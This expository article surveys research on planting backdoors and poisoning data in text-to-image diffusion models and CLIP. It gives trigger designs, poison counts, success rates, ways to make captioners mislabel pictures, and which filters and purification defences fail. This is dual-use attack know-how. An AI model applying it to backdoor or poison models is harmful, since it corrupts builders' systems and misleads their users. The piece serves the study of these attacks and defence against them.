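The attacker can change a caption by swapping a word. Trying to get the same effect by editing pictures would mean painting a cat over the dog in each one, in a matching pose and light, while leaving the umbrella alone. Changing the caption also keeps the picture natural and consistent with the rest of the caption, and the attacker can take the cat pictures from an existing collection. Zhai and colleagues cite both the match between image and text and the reduced need for extra data. They used 500 pairs for each swap, 250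 for each object.

The denoiser learns to match the frozen copy's predictions, which reflect what the clean model learned about cats from a training set much larger than these 250 pictures. If it had to predict the actual noise in the pictures instead, it could memorise them. The trigger's effect seems to extend beyond the words in the captions, since the altered model also drew a kitten when the prompt contained "puppy" and the trigger.

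### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhai and colleagues trained the patch backdoors for 2,000 steps and the others for 8,000. They then measured attack success on prompts with the trigger and image quality, using FID, on prompts without it.

| Target | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | – | 12.97 |
| Patch: a detailed landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch: a smiling face drawn in lines | 88.5% | 13.30 |
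| Patch: the letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Black-and-white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour painting | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

FID rose by at most 0.47 and fell slightly for the object swaps. The patches worked almost every time, except for the face, while the other targets appeared in about two thirds of the images.

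To see how much the regularisation term contributed, Zhai and colleagues compared training with it to plain poisoning, where the attacker only mixes patched pairs into the training data. They ran this comparison only for the patch, and trained with both methods for 4,000 steps. Plain poisoning gave a worse FID at every proportion of patched pairs they tried. It also reproduced the patch less exactly, so the regularisation term protected clean prompts without making the patch less exact.

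The success rates come from classifiers that the team trained for the purpose. On ordinary test images, these were over 95 percent accurate at spotting a patch or a style and over 90 percent accurate at spotting an object. Lin and colleagues object that such classifiers take time to train, fit only one target each, and don't check whether the rest of the prompt survives. They repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GPT-4o as the judge:

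| Target | Target present | Rest of the prompt kept |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| Black-and-white photo | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| Cat instead of dog | 40.3% | 82.2% |

The patch result held up, and the style result was better than in the original paper. The object swap scored much lower, at 40.3 percent instead of 65.8, and only 24.8 percent when measured with an off-the-shelf image classifier. The 24.8 percent figure is probably too low, because the classifier gives each picture a single label and recognised the requested object in only 54 percent of this model's pictures for clean prompts, whereas GPT-4o found 84 percent of the requested content.

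The different judges may also explain part of the gap between the two papers. Zhai and colleagues trained their object classifier on pictures of the two objects, so it had to label every picture as one or the other, even a malformed animal that resembled neither. GPT-4o could answer that a picture contained no cat. The base models also differed slightly, and neither team ran both kinds of judge on the same pictures.

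In the same benchmark, the target prompt attack on the text encoder almost always drew the cat but lost the rest of the scene. BadT2I mostly kept the scene but often still drew the dog instead of the cat. For the black-and-white style, BadT2I succeeded slightly less often than the target attribute attack but kept much more of the rest of the prompt. Training the denoiser for BadT2I took between about four and eight and a half hours, depending on the target, while the encoder attacks took less than ten minutes.

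### What the trigger attends to

Zhai and colleagues plotted the trigger's cross-attention map for "[trigger] A dog runs across the field" in three altered models. The trigger's attention was concentrated where the patch appeared in the model with the patch, but spread over the whole image in the model with the black-and-white style.

In the object swap, the trigger's attention fell mainly on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. This suggests that the word "dog" still produces an animal of about the right size in the right place, and that the trigger changes the details to those of a cat. It would also explain why the rest of the scene changes so little. But the attention maps come from a single prompt, and they show where a token's information goes without proving that it causes what appears there. A stronger test would be to block the trigger's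 attention in those places and check whether the dog came back.

Pictures taken partway through denoising show the target emerging over many steps. The trigger changes the noise prediction at each step, and these small changes add up.

### Why a patch is quicker to learn

Zhai and colleagues also tracked the attacks during training. The patch attack stopped improving after about 2,000 steps, and the object and style attacks after about 8,000. The researchers conclude that diffusion models learn pixel information faster than semantic information.

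The noise formula suggests a reason. Suppose that the target is always the same picture, with latent $z^*$. Rearranging the formula that mixes noise into the latent gives

$$\epsilon = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z^*}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The denoiser receives $z_t$ and $t$, so once it has memorised $z^*$ it can calculate the noise exactly. Similarly, once it has memorised a patch, it can calculate the noise almost exactly in the corner the patch covers, whatever the rest of the picture contains. Every training example therefore trains the denoiser to reproduce the same patch in the same corner, which covers one sixteenth of a 512-by-512 image.

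A cat has no fixed $z^*$, because the right prediction depends on where the animal is, which way it faces, the lighting and the rest of the caption. The denoiser has to learn a change that works across all those cases. A style has no fixed picture either, since a black-and-white train looks different from a black-and-white beach.

Lin and colleagues explain the weak object swap differently. They suspect that this kind of training suits targets that don't conflict with the prompt. A patch or a style can be added to a dog, but a cat has to replace the dog. Their success rates fit this explanation, since the style did nearly as well as the patch. But it can't explain the speed of learning, because the style took as many steps as the object swap in the original experiments. Both explanations could be right, since the fixed picture may make the patch quick to learn while the conflict makes the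 swap less reliable at the end of training.

The speeds aren't perfectly comparable, because the patch had a different loss from the other two targets and was tracked by pixel error rather than CLIP score. But a further experiment also suggests that the model learns the patch fastest. Zhai and colleagues trained all three backdoors into one model, each with its own trigger, and gave the patch only about a tenth of the training steps. It still reached 98.1 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for the object swap and 72.9 percent for the style.

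### VillanDiffusion and the fixed picture

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) presents a single framework for backdoors in several kinds of diffusion model. It covers triggers in the starting noise and, for text-to-image models, in the caption.

In the version that Lin and colleagues tested, the target is one complete picture. The attacker pairs captions that contain the trigger with that picture, and the altered model should draw it for any triggered prompt, whatever else the prompt asks for. This extends the patch target to the whole image, so the rearranged noise formula applies everywhere.

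Lin and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on captioned portraits of celebrities, using the phrase "latte coffee" as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target. The mean squared error between the model's triggered output and the target picture was 0.0010, the lowest of the five fixed-picture attacks they compared. Training took a little over 29 hours, the longest of the five.

They conclude that the attack sacrifices a lot of normal quality, because its FID was 28.81 while the version without text scored 13.50. Those figures are hard to compare because the version without text was a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, while the version with text was Stable Diffusion trained on portraits. An FID for the portrait model before the attack would show how much damage the backdoor did.

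This model's attention maps look quite different from those of BadT2I. When the prompt contains the trigger, the maps for all the words become nearly alike. This makes sense if the target picture is the same whatever the rest of the prompt says, because the denoiser then doesn't need to link different words to different parts of the image.

### Many concepts in one model

The three backdoors that Zhai and colleagues planted in one model barely interfered with one another. Each backdoor's success rate stayed within about four percentage points of its rate when planted alone, and the model's FID was 13.49. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 500 backdoors together.

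In this threat model, people download, alter and reshare a model, so several attackers may each add backdoors without knowing about the others. Each backdoor ties a trigger to one source concept and one target. In one example, a prompt containing "sunglass" and the trigger produces an image of a sandwich, but the trigger should do nothing in a prompt about something else.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways such backdoors can interfere with each other. If different attackers tie the same word to different targets, training pushes the word toward incompatible meanings. And if the attention maps of several altered concepts overlap, the model mixes up which part of the picture belongs to which word. As backdoors accumulate, pictures become distorted even for clean prompts. Following earlier research on poisoned image models, Wang and colleagues call this collapse "implosion." They illustrate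 both kinds of interference but don't measure how much each contributes.

Their remedy, Hydra, first chooses triggers by searching rare words for ones that move the source concept's embedding towards the target. It penalises candidates that move the embedding too far from the original prompt, make different triggered prompts look alike, or disturb prompts about other concepts.

Training then has two stages. In the first, the text encoder learns to keep the backdoored concepts distinct from one another and from clean prompts. One loss comes from a small added classifier that predicts from the embedding which backdoor, if any, a prompt contains. A second loss pulls each triggered prompt towards images of its target. In the second stage, the denoiser trains on clean and triggered examples while the encoder continues to adapt. Hydra therefore changes both networks, whereas BadT2I keeps the encoder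 frozen.

The second stage also includes unaltered pictures whose captions contain a trigger without the right source concept, so the denoiser learns to ignore the trigger unless that concept is also present. Wang and colleagues call this trigger-clean regularisation. It adds to BadT2I's regularisation, which teaches the denoiser what to do when the trigger is absent.

In the main experiment, eight simulated attackers altered Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, all using the same method. The researchers compared Hydra with five other methods: VillanDiffusion; Struppek and colleagues' encoder attack; EvilEdit, which edits the denoiser's weights directly; BAGM, which can alter the encoder or the denoiser; and Nightshade, which uses poisoned image-caption pairs. The table gives the results with captioned images from LAION. People judged the success rate and the clean accuracy, the share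 of pictures for clean prompts that matched the prompt.

| Method | ASR, 50 pairs | ASR, 500 pairs | Clean accuracy, 50 pairs | Clean accuracy, 500 pairs | FID, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | – | – | 100% | 100% | 18.70 |
| EvilEdit | 78.3% | 25.8% | 60.1% | 22.4% | 80.92 |
| Encoder attack | 74.2% | 62.7% | 91.3% | 80.8% | 22.47 |
| BAGM | 67.5% | 58.6% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 21.57 |
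| VillanDiffusion | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 23.19 |
| Nightshade | 81.8% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 59.1% | 21.57 |
| Hydra | 98.8% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 20.11 |

Increasing the number of pairs from 50 to 500 reduced clean accuracy for every method, though only slightly for Hydra. Nightshade's triggers succeeded more often, but its pictures for clean prompts got much worse. With EvilEdit, both the backdoors and the normal behaviour collapsed.

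VillanDiffusion's score of zero probably reflects the test more than the method. The framework reproduced its target almost exactly when Lin and colleagues used it to produce one fixed picture. Here it had to turn many different concepts into many others while following the rest of each prompt. The comparison omits BadT2I, the published method with the most similar aims, so we don't know how far BadT2I's object swap would scale.

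Wang and colleagues tested the two main parts of the remedy separately with 50 pairs:

| Trigger | Training | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 76.1% | 74.0% |
| Searched | Ordinary | 85.0% | 82.7% |
| Random | Two-stage | 92.5% | 45.3% |
| Searched | Two-stage | 98.8% | 98.3% |

The two-stage training on its own made the backdoors stronger but seriously worsened performance on clean prompts. With well-chosen triggers, the same training improved both backdoor strength and performance on clean prompts. This is probably because the training pushes triggered prompts strongly towards their targets, so when a trigger resembles ordinary text, ordinary prompts shift towards those targets too.

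To check for interference, the search tries each candidate on prompts taken from the concept pairs outside the attacker's own set. But the paper's scenario assumes that attackers don't coordinate, so a real attacker would have to guess which concepts others had altered. The experiments don't show how well the search would work with bad guesses.

In another test, Wang and colleagues applied all six methods to one model in turn, with 50 pairs divided among them. Hydra's backdoors succeeded 97.9 percent of the time when it came last and 89.2 percent when it came first. Later attackers can therefore weaken an earlier backdoor without knowing that it exists, although Hydra's backdoors still usually worked in this test.

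The evidence for these numbers is limited. The human scores come from 100 randomly chosen pictures per model, each judged by one person, which is too few to cover every pair when a model has 500 pairs. Hydra also scores 95.1 percent at 500 pairs on an automatic test, which counts a picture as correct if its CLIP score exceeds the 25th percentile of scores from clean pictures. About a quarter of clean pictures should fail this test, but the unaltered model passes it 95.9 percent of the time, so the threshold must come from a different set of pictures or work differently from the description.

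Two other results are odd. EvilEdit has identical figures for all three data sets in the study, down to the second decimal of FID. It needs no training data, so the researchers may have run it once and repeated the row, but the unaltered model's FID varies between the data sets. Hydra's clean accuracy with ImageNet photographs rose from 62.5 percent at 50 pairs to 91.6 percent at 500, although it should have fallen if more backdoors always caused more interference.

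Wang and colleagues also report human-judged success rates of 96.6 percent on Stable Diffusion XL and 94.7 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5, both larger and newer than the model in the main experiment. Clean accuracy stayed above 96 percent on both models.

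## What can an attacker do by publishing captioned images alone?

An attacker who can only publish captioned images can't use BadT2I's regularisation term or anything else that needs control of training. The planted pairs are also diluted by all the clean ones that the model builder collects.

Much of the research on this route studies attacks that corrupt an ordinary word, so that everyone who asks for a dog gets a cat. These attacks are data poisoning but not backdoors, because they have no hidden trigger. They still provide the best evidence of how few published image-caption pairs can change what an image model draws.

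### Why a few hundred pairs can be enough

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) corrupted ordinary concepts in this way. They argue that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends much less on the size of the whole training set than on the number of examples for the targeted concept. To change what a model draws for "dog", the attacker only has to outweigh the training images for "dog" and closely related words. People had assumed that poisoning a model trained on hundreds of millions of images would take millions of bad examples, because attacks on image classifiers typically need to poison 5 to 20 percent of the training data.

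Most concepts appear in only a small share of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned web images. The word "dog" appears in about 0.1 percent of the captions, "dragon" in 0.049 percent and "alien" in less than 0.01 percent. More than 92 percent of the nouns counted each appear with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04 percent of the collection. Even when captions with related words are included, over 92 percent of concepts each have less than 0.2 percent of the data.

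The simple form of the attack pairs captions about one thing with pictures of another, such as dog captions with cat pictures. Shan and colleagues tried it on 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles) and four models. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three already trained models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pairs. Companies often update models this way because training from scratch is expensive.

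| Training | Clean examples related to each concept, on average | Mislabelled pairs | Success, judged by CLIP | Success, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 2,260 | 500 | 77% | 82% |
| From scratch | 2,260 | 1,000 | 92% | 98% |
| Update of a trained model | 986,000 | 750 | 85% | 85% |
| Update of a trained model | 986,000 | 1,000 | over 90% | over 90% |

An attack counted as successful if the picture was no longer recognisable as the requested concept. A dog too malformed to recognise therefore counted, even if the picture didn't show what the attacker had chosen. The unaltered models produced pictures that met this criterion less than 8 percent of the time.

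The trained models had learned each concept from over 400 times as many clean examples, yet the attack needed at most twice as many mislabelled pairs. This is probably because the models had seen nearly all those clean examples before the update began. If "dog" accounts for 0.1 percent of the captions, 100,000 new pairs include only about 100 clean examples of dogs, far fewer than 750 mislabelled ones. With a much larger update batch, the attacker would have more clean examples to outnumber.

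Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style shows in the whole picture and an object only in part of it.

Mislabelled pairs are also easy to find. A model that scores how well a caption fits its picture caught 89 percent of them, while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the clean data. Shan and colleagues therefore built a stronger attack, Nightshade, which keeps the caption true and changes the picture slightly, so that a photograph still looks like a dog to people but an image model extracts the features of a cat from it. About 100 of these pictures had the same effect as several hundred mislabelled ones, and the caption check missed more than half of them. The team released the tool for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission.

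### Damage to other words

Poisoning "dog" also damages the images a model generates for related words, such as "puppy" and "husky". In SDXL, 100 Nightshade images produced a failure rate of 85 percent on the poisoned concept, 76 percent on the most closely related concepts and 5 percent (about the same as an unaltered model) on the most distant ones. Tripling the number of Nightshade images raised the rate for the closely related concepts to 96 percent but hardly changed it for the distant ones.

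The damage spread much further in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). That study also corrupted an ordinary prompt, "a photo of a cat", without a hidden trigger. The altered Stable Diffusion 2 responded to it with a hateful meme, such as an antisemitic caricature. The attacker runs the fine-tuning, so the study doesn't test what someone could do by publishing images alone. But the attack uses the same kind of training material, with only 5 to 50 falsely captioned pictures.

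With 20 pictures, the output closely resembled the target meme for all four memes tested. Features of the meme also appeared for the prompts "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a truck" and "a photo of an airplane". Targeting the caricature raised the model's FID from 40.4 to 91.9.

Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute the spread to how similarly the model represents the concepts. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt with the unaltered model and measured how alike the sets were. The more a concept's pictures resembled those for "cat", the more strongly the poisoning affected it. Even trucks, the least similar, scored about 60 percent.

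This correlation covers only four concepts, one of which was the target. The shared wording may also have contributed, because every poisoned caption and every test prompt began with "a photo of a". But the wording can't be the whole explanation, since FID also got worse on everyday captions from MS-COCO.

The two studies probably disagree about trucks because they used different amounts of clean data. In the SDXL experiments, the poisoned pictures were mixed with 100,000 others, which kept the word "truck" tied to trucks. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained on the poisoned pictures alone. When they added a single correctly captioned picture of a dog, the model drew dogs, trucks and airplanes normally again and FID fell back to 49.4, though the meme became slightly weaker for "cat". An attacker who only publishes images doesn't need to add clean pictures, because the builder's other data protects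 unrelated words in the same way.

When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 images each, FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, and the model produced poor images even for prompts that the attack had not targeted. The attack used 25,000 poisoned images, a quarter of the number of clean pairs in the update.

### When software writes the captions

The mislabelling attack depends on the builder keeping the attacker's caption, and many builders no longer do. Web text often describes its picture badly, and better captions make a better image model, so builders have begun to replace it. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, looked up where the captions for 13 popular image models came from. They found no information for three, including SDXL and FLUX. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 used text from the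 web. The other eight, starting with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, all used captions from a vision-language model, which takes in a picture and writes a description of it.

Recaptioning should defeat simple mislabelling. If a picture of a cat has a caption about a dog, the captioner replaces it with one about a cat. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues argue this without measuring it, but it is hard to see how the attack could survive unless the builder also kept some of the old captions.

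Nightshade's altered pictures still work after they are given new captions. Shan and colleagues used the captioning model BLIP to write new captions for a whole poisoned data set, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percent. The altered dog pictures already had true captions about dogs, so new captions about dogs made little difference.

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues instead made the captioner write the false caption. Their attack also corrupts ordinary concepts and plants no hidden trigger. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of a statue photograph so that people still see a statue but the captioner describes a cat. The builder then trains on the statue picture with a cat caption, as in the old mislabelling attack, except that the builder's own software wrote the caption.

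They tried this on three captioners that anyone can download, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They counted a false caption only if it named the attacker's object, left out the real one, and matched a picture of the attacker's object better than it matched the original picture. On LAION-Aesthetics, the captioners made this mistake for 71 to 73 percent of the altered pictures. On Photo-Concept-Bucket, which has many high-resolution photographs, the rate was 89 to 93 percent. The researchers suspect that detailed photographs leave more room to hide the changes.

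They then trained image models on the results, poisoning 25 concepts at once:

| Image model | Training set | Poisoned pairs per concept | Poisoned share of the set | Failure on poisoned concepts | Same test with false captions written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | about 500,000 pairs, from scratch | 500 | 2.5% | 97% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 12,500 pairs, fine-tuning | 125 | 25% | 95% | 85% |
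| SDXL | 12,500 pairs, fine-tuning | 125 | 25% | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 12,500 pairs, fine-tuning | 125 | 25% | 99% | 100% |

An unaltered Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 9 percent of the time. FLUX uses a diffusion transformer and the other three models use U-Nets, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on the type of denoiser. This makes sense because the attacker designs the pictures to fool the captioner, and any image model trained on the resulting captions learns the mistake.

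As in the Nightshade experiments, failure means that a classifier didn't find the requested concept. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues write that the pictures often showed the attacker's object instead, but they don't say how often. They also generated only ten pictures for each concept.

A training set that is one quarter poison is very different from a web crawl. Each concept's 125 poisoned pairs are only 1 percent of the set, though, and smaller doses also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model's failure rate was 58 percent with 25 pairs per concept and 82 percent with 50. But a fine-tuning set of 12,500 pairs contains few clean pictures of each concept to compete with the poison. The model trained from scratch is a better guide to what would happen with a larger set, although the researchers could afford only one such run.

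The counts of poisoned pairs in these experiments include only pictures that had already fooled the captioner, and an attacker can't usually guarantee that every picture will. If 72 percent of the altered pictures work, an attacker needs about 174 of them to get 125 false captions, even if the builder collects them all.

### How a builder can protect the captioner

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues tested defences on the four pairs of concepts that their attack confused most easily, using CogVLM and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before captioning eliminated the false captions, and the image model then failed on 4 percent of prompts, no more than an unaltered model. Blurring worked nearly as well, but with random noise the model still failed on 58 percent of prompts.

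A builder can also filter the pairs after captioning. The team set each filter to discard 5 percent of the clean data and counted how much of the poison it removed:

| What the filter checks | Poison removed |
|---|---|
| Image quality | 6% |
| Caption wording | 1% |
| Unusually high training loss | 45% |
| Match between picture and caption | 100% |

The first two results aren't surprising, because the pictures look fine and the captions read well, and only the combination is wrong. Compression and the check on matching captions both worked well against an attacker who hadn't anticipated them, but one who prepares for them can defeat either.

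Defences that used more computation worked better. Diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean up a picture, cut false captions to 1.7 percent even against a prepared attacker. But it also degraded clean pictures, making their captions so poor that the usual quality cut-off would discard more than a quarter of the training set. Purifying 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one graphics processor. Running three captioners and choosing among their captions partly at random reduced false captions to 38 percent, but the image model still failed on 60 percent of prompts for the poisoned concepts.

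Keeping the captioner private gives some protection. Microsoft's commercial captioning service gave false captions for 42 percent of the altered pictures, and Google's did so for 45 percent, although the researchers had no access to either model. Image models trained on the pictures that Microsoft's service miscaptioned failed 82 percent of the time, and those trained on the pictures that Google's miscaptioned failed 73 percent of the time. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft answered that it saw no security impact.

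### Would a trigger survive recaptioning?

A trigger such as a Cyrillic "о" or a zero-width space exists only in the text. Suppose an attacker publishes pictures of a teapot with captions that contain the Cyrillic letter, and the model's builder replaces the captions with ones written by software. Nothing in the pictures would make the software write a Cyrillic letter, so the new captions describe the teapots correctly and the trigger disappears before training begins. If the builder mixes old and new captions, some of the triggers remain in the training data.

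This reasoning seems sound, but neither group that studied recaptioning tested it. Shan and colleagues recaptioned only their altered pictures, which contained no trigger, and Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues didn't use triggers either. An attacker might be able to alter a picture so that the captioner writes a trigger. The published experiments only made captioners name common objects and actions, and getting one to produce an invisible character is presumably much harder because captioners are unlikely to write one.

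If the trigger is an ordinary word that describes something visible in the picture, the captioner may well write it without the attacker's help.

### Two everyday words as a trigger

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, plant a hidden trigger made of a pair of words, such as "president" and "writing". The trigger is meant to make the model add details that the user didn't ask for, such as a bald head and a red tie. In this example, each poisoned picture shows a bald president in a red tie, writing. The caption mentions the president and the writing but not the baldness or the tie.

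Such a caption is true but incomplete, so a filter that compares pictures with captions has no mismatch to detect. Naseh and colleagues used only image-caption pairs that passed a standard filter of this kind. They added clean pairs containing just one of the two words, so that the model would learn to react only when both appear together.

Each backdoor used 400 poisoned pictures. A search of a web collection found too few suitable ones, so the pictures were made with a commercial image generator for about 13 to 18 dollars per backdoor.

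The researchers wrote 300 varied prompts to test each backdoor and generated 20 pictures from each prompt. They used LLaVA to check each picture for the detail. On a sample of 500 pictures, its results matched human judgments about 90 percent of the time for one backdoor and 98 percent for another.

| Trigger words | Added detail | Model | Both words: clean model | Both words: altered model | One word: clean model | One word: altered model |
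|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, red tie | SDXL | 12.0% | 64.6% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Chinese, eating | old person | SDXL | 43.9% | 68.8% | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| professor, cinematic | woman | SDXL | 8.6% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 48.8% |
| president, writing | yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 13.5% | 50.2% | 19.9% | 21.7% |
| doctor, reading | dark skin | Stable Diffusion 2 | 18.2% | 80.8% | 13.2% | 32.6% |
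| Einstein, writing | top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.6% | 9.9% |

The abstract gives the increase as four- to eightfold, which holds for four of the six backdoors. The increase for the yellow wall was just under fourfold, and old people became only 1.6 times as common because the clean model already drew them in 44 percent of the pictures.

The requirement for both words worked well for the red tie, the yellow wall and the top hat. It mostly failed for the professor, since one word alone produced a woman in about half the pictures. That would expose the backdoor to many more users than the attacker intended. But one picture of a female professor gives a user no reason to suspect anything, and only someone who generated many pictures and counted the women would notice.

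CLIP scores differed from the clean model's by at most 0.1 points, whether the prompt contained both words, one or neither. The scores could hardly have revealed the problem, because they measure how well the picture matches the prompt, which doesn't mention ties or hats.

Naseh and colleagues also mixed the 400 poisoned pairs into training sets of 10,000 to 200,000 pairs, as might happen in a web crawl. Even in the largest set, where the poisoned pairs made up 0.2 percent, the added detail was much more common than in a clean model's images. Further training on clean pairs weakened the effect as the amount of clean data grew, but the detail was still more common than in a clean model's images after training on 50,000 pairs. The mixed sets also contained the attacker's clean single-word pairs, so an attacker would have to get those collected too.

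Recaptioning could preserve this backdoor or weaken it. A captioner would probably write "president" and "writing", so the trigger would survive. But a thorough captioner would also mention the red tie. The model could then connect the tie with its own word in the caption, and might link it less strongly to the trigger. Naseh and colleagues didn't test this.

### Poisoned captions in CLIP's training data

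An attacker could also try to reach the text encoder through published captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) poisons CLIP's training data to plant hidden triggers. A separate attack in the paper uses no trigger and ties a specific picture to a false description.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker pairs pictures of boats with captions about other things and adds a trigger to each caption, either the rare word "zx" or the sentence "Please return high-quality results." The captions describe many different subjects and share only the trigger, so CLIP learns to connect it with boats. The attacker also selects and rewrites captions so that they represent their subjects well and read naturally.

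Yao and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch, each on a million pairs from one of two web collections, CC3M and YFCC15M. For the word trigger they used 20 boat pictures with five captions each. These 100 pairs made up 0.01 percent of the data. They then used captions about other subjects, with the trigger added, as queries in an image search:

| Trigger | Training data | Boat ranked first, random captions | Boat ranked first, selected captions |
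|---|---|---|---|
| Word | CC3M | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| Word | YFCC15M | 50.5% | 70.6% |
| Sentence | CC3M | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Sentence | YFCC15M | 67.0% | 79.1% |

Without an attack, the figure was 0.4 percent. Careful captions clearly helped the attack, but the trigger worked most of the time even with random ones. SafeCLIP, which tries to separate safe from suspicious pairs during training, was the most effective of three published defences, reducing the word trigger's rate on CC3M from 92.7 to 29.7 percent.

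These experiments covered classification and image search, and Yao and colleagues didn't report a test of image generation. Their backdoor may not work there, even though Struppek and colleagues found that encoder backdoors built to control image generation also worked in image search. CLIP compares pictures only with the end marker's vector, so a trigger might move that vector towards boats and leave enough of the original request in the other tokens' vectors for the denoiser to draw it. Someone would have to train an image model on such an encoder to find out.

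The attack also requires someone to train a new CLIP on scraped data, whereas most people who build image models use an existing one. The models in these experiments were weak even without an attack, classifying only 33 percent of clean test pictures correctly when trained on CC3M and 11 percent when trained on YFCC15M. A CLIP trained on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs might respond differently to 100 poisoned ones.

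### How many pairs, and how realistic?

| Study | Hidden trigger? | Poisoned pairs | Share of training data | Main departure from a real web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, simple mislabelling | No | 500 to 1,000 per concept | 0.05% to 1% per concept | Builder keeps the attacker's captions |
| Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues | No | 125 or 500 per concept | 25% or 2.5% for 25 concepts | Every poisoned picture has fooled the captioner |
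| Wu, Yu and colleagues | No | 5 to 50 | 100% in the basic attack | Attacker runs the training |
| Naseh and colleagues | Yes, two everyday words | 400, plus clean pairs | as little as 0.2% | Builder keeps the attacker's captions |
| Yao and colleagues, word trigger | Yes, a rare word | 100 | 0.01% | Small CLIP model, no image generation |

The study by Wu, Yu and colleagues used five pictures, the smallest number here, but it is the least informative about web crawls because its basic attack had no clean data to overcome. The model updates in the Nightshade study are closest to something a company might do. Poisoning them took 750 to 1,000 mislabelled pairs per concept, or about 100 altered pictures.

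None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on more than about a million pairs, while commercial models train on hundreds of millions. Shan and colleagues found that as the clean data grew, the number of altered pictures needed stayed at about 2 percent of the clean examples related to the concept. If that ratio held for all 600 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic, corrupting "alien" would take about 1,400 pictures and "dragon" about 12,500. This extrapolates a long way from one small model, but it suggests that attacking a full training run would take thousands of pictures for many concepts, which is more than the headline figure of 100 but far fewer than the millions people had assumed.

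Those figures also count the pictures the builder collects, so an attacker who doesn't know which sites the builder will scrape has to publish more. None of the five studies measured what share of planted pictures ends up in a real training set.

There is less evidence for hidden triggers than for corrupted concepts. Naseh and colleagues planted hidden triggers in image models through training data alone, as did Zhai and colleagues in the plain poisoning runs they compared with BadT2I. In both cases, the image model trained on the attacker's captions unchanged.

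## How do learned tokens, adapters and direct weight edits carry a trigger?

An attacker who can distribute a finished model file needs much less data than one who can only publish captioned images. The methods in this section use a few pictures or none, and several take only seconds or minutes.

Many of these backdoors use an everyday phrase such as "cool car" as the trigger. This is difficult because the text encoder gives "cool car" and "car" similar embeddings, but the model has to generate completely different images for them.

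### A new word from a few pictures

Personalisation methods let an image model depict something that was not in its training data, such as one particular dog. The user supplies a few photographs and a name, often "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a made-up label. Later prompts containing that name should produce images of that dog.

Textual Inversion adds an entry to the tokeniser's vocabulary. The text encoder first looks up a stored vector for each token, so the new entry needs one too. Training adjusts that vector until the frozen denoiser draws the intended subject, such as a particular dog.

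DreamBooth does not change the vocabulary. The tokeniser splits "[V]" into the existing tokens "[", "V" and "]", and training changes the denoiser so that it draws the dog when given their embeddings.

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues turned both methods into backdoors by supplying the wrong pictures, in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). In one example, they used Textual Inversion to teach a model the name "beautiful car" from photographs of a Chow Chow. The prompt "A photo of a beautiful car on a road" produced the dog, while "A photo of a car on a road" still produced a car. Each backdoor required four to six pictures.

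Textual Inversion turns the whole phrase "beautiful car" into one new vocabulary entry with its own vector. "Beautiful" and "car" keep their old entries, so the similarity between "beautiful car" and "car" doesn't matter. If a prompt doesn't contain the phrase, the new vector is never used and the model does exactly what it did before.

DreamBooth has no such separation. The embeddings of "[V] car" stay close to those of ordinary cars, and the denoiser has to learn to draw, say, a backpack from them. Huang and colleagues tested each method with two triggers and five targets:

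| Measure | Unaltered model | Textual Inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with "[V] car" | – | 99–100% | 44–99% |
| Success with "[V] fridge" | – | 100% | 89–100% |
| Clean prompt for a car draws a car | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Clean prompt for a fridge draws a fridge | 94% | 99% | 6% |
| Clean prompt for a dog draws a dog | 100% | 100% | 54% |

The clean-prompt figures for the altered models are averages over ten models. DreamBooth did so much damage that most users would notice it at once. A regularisation term like BadT2I's might have limited the damage.

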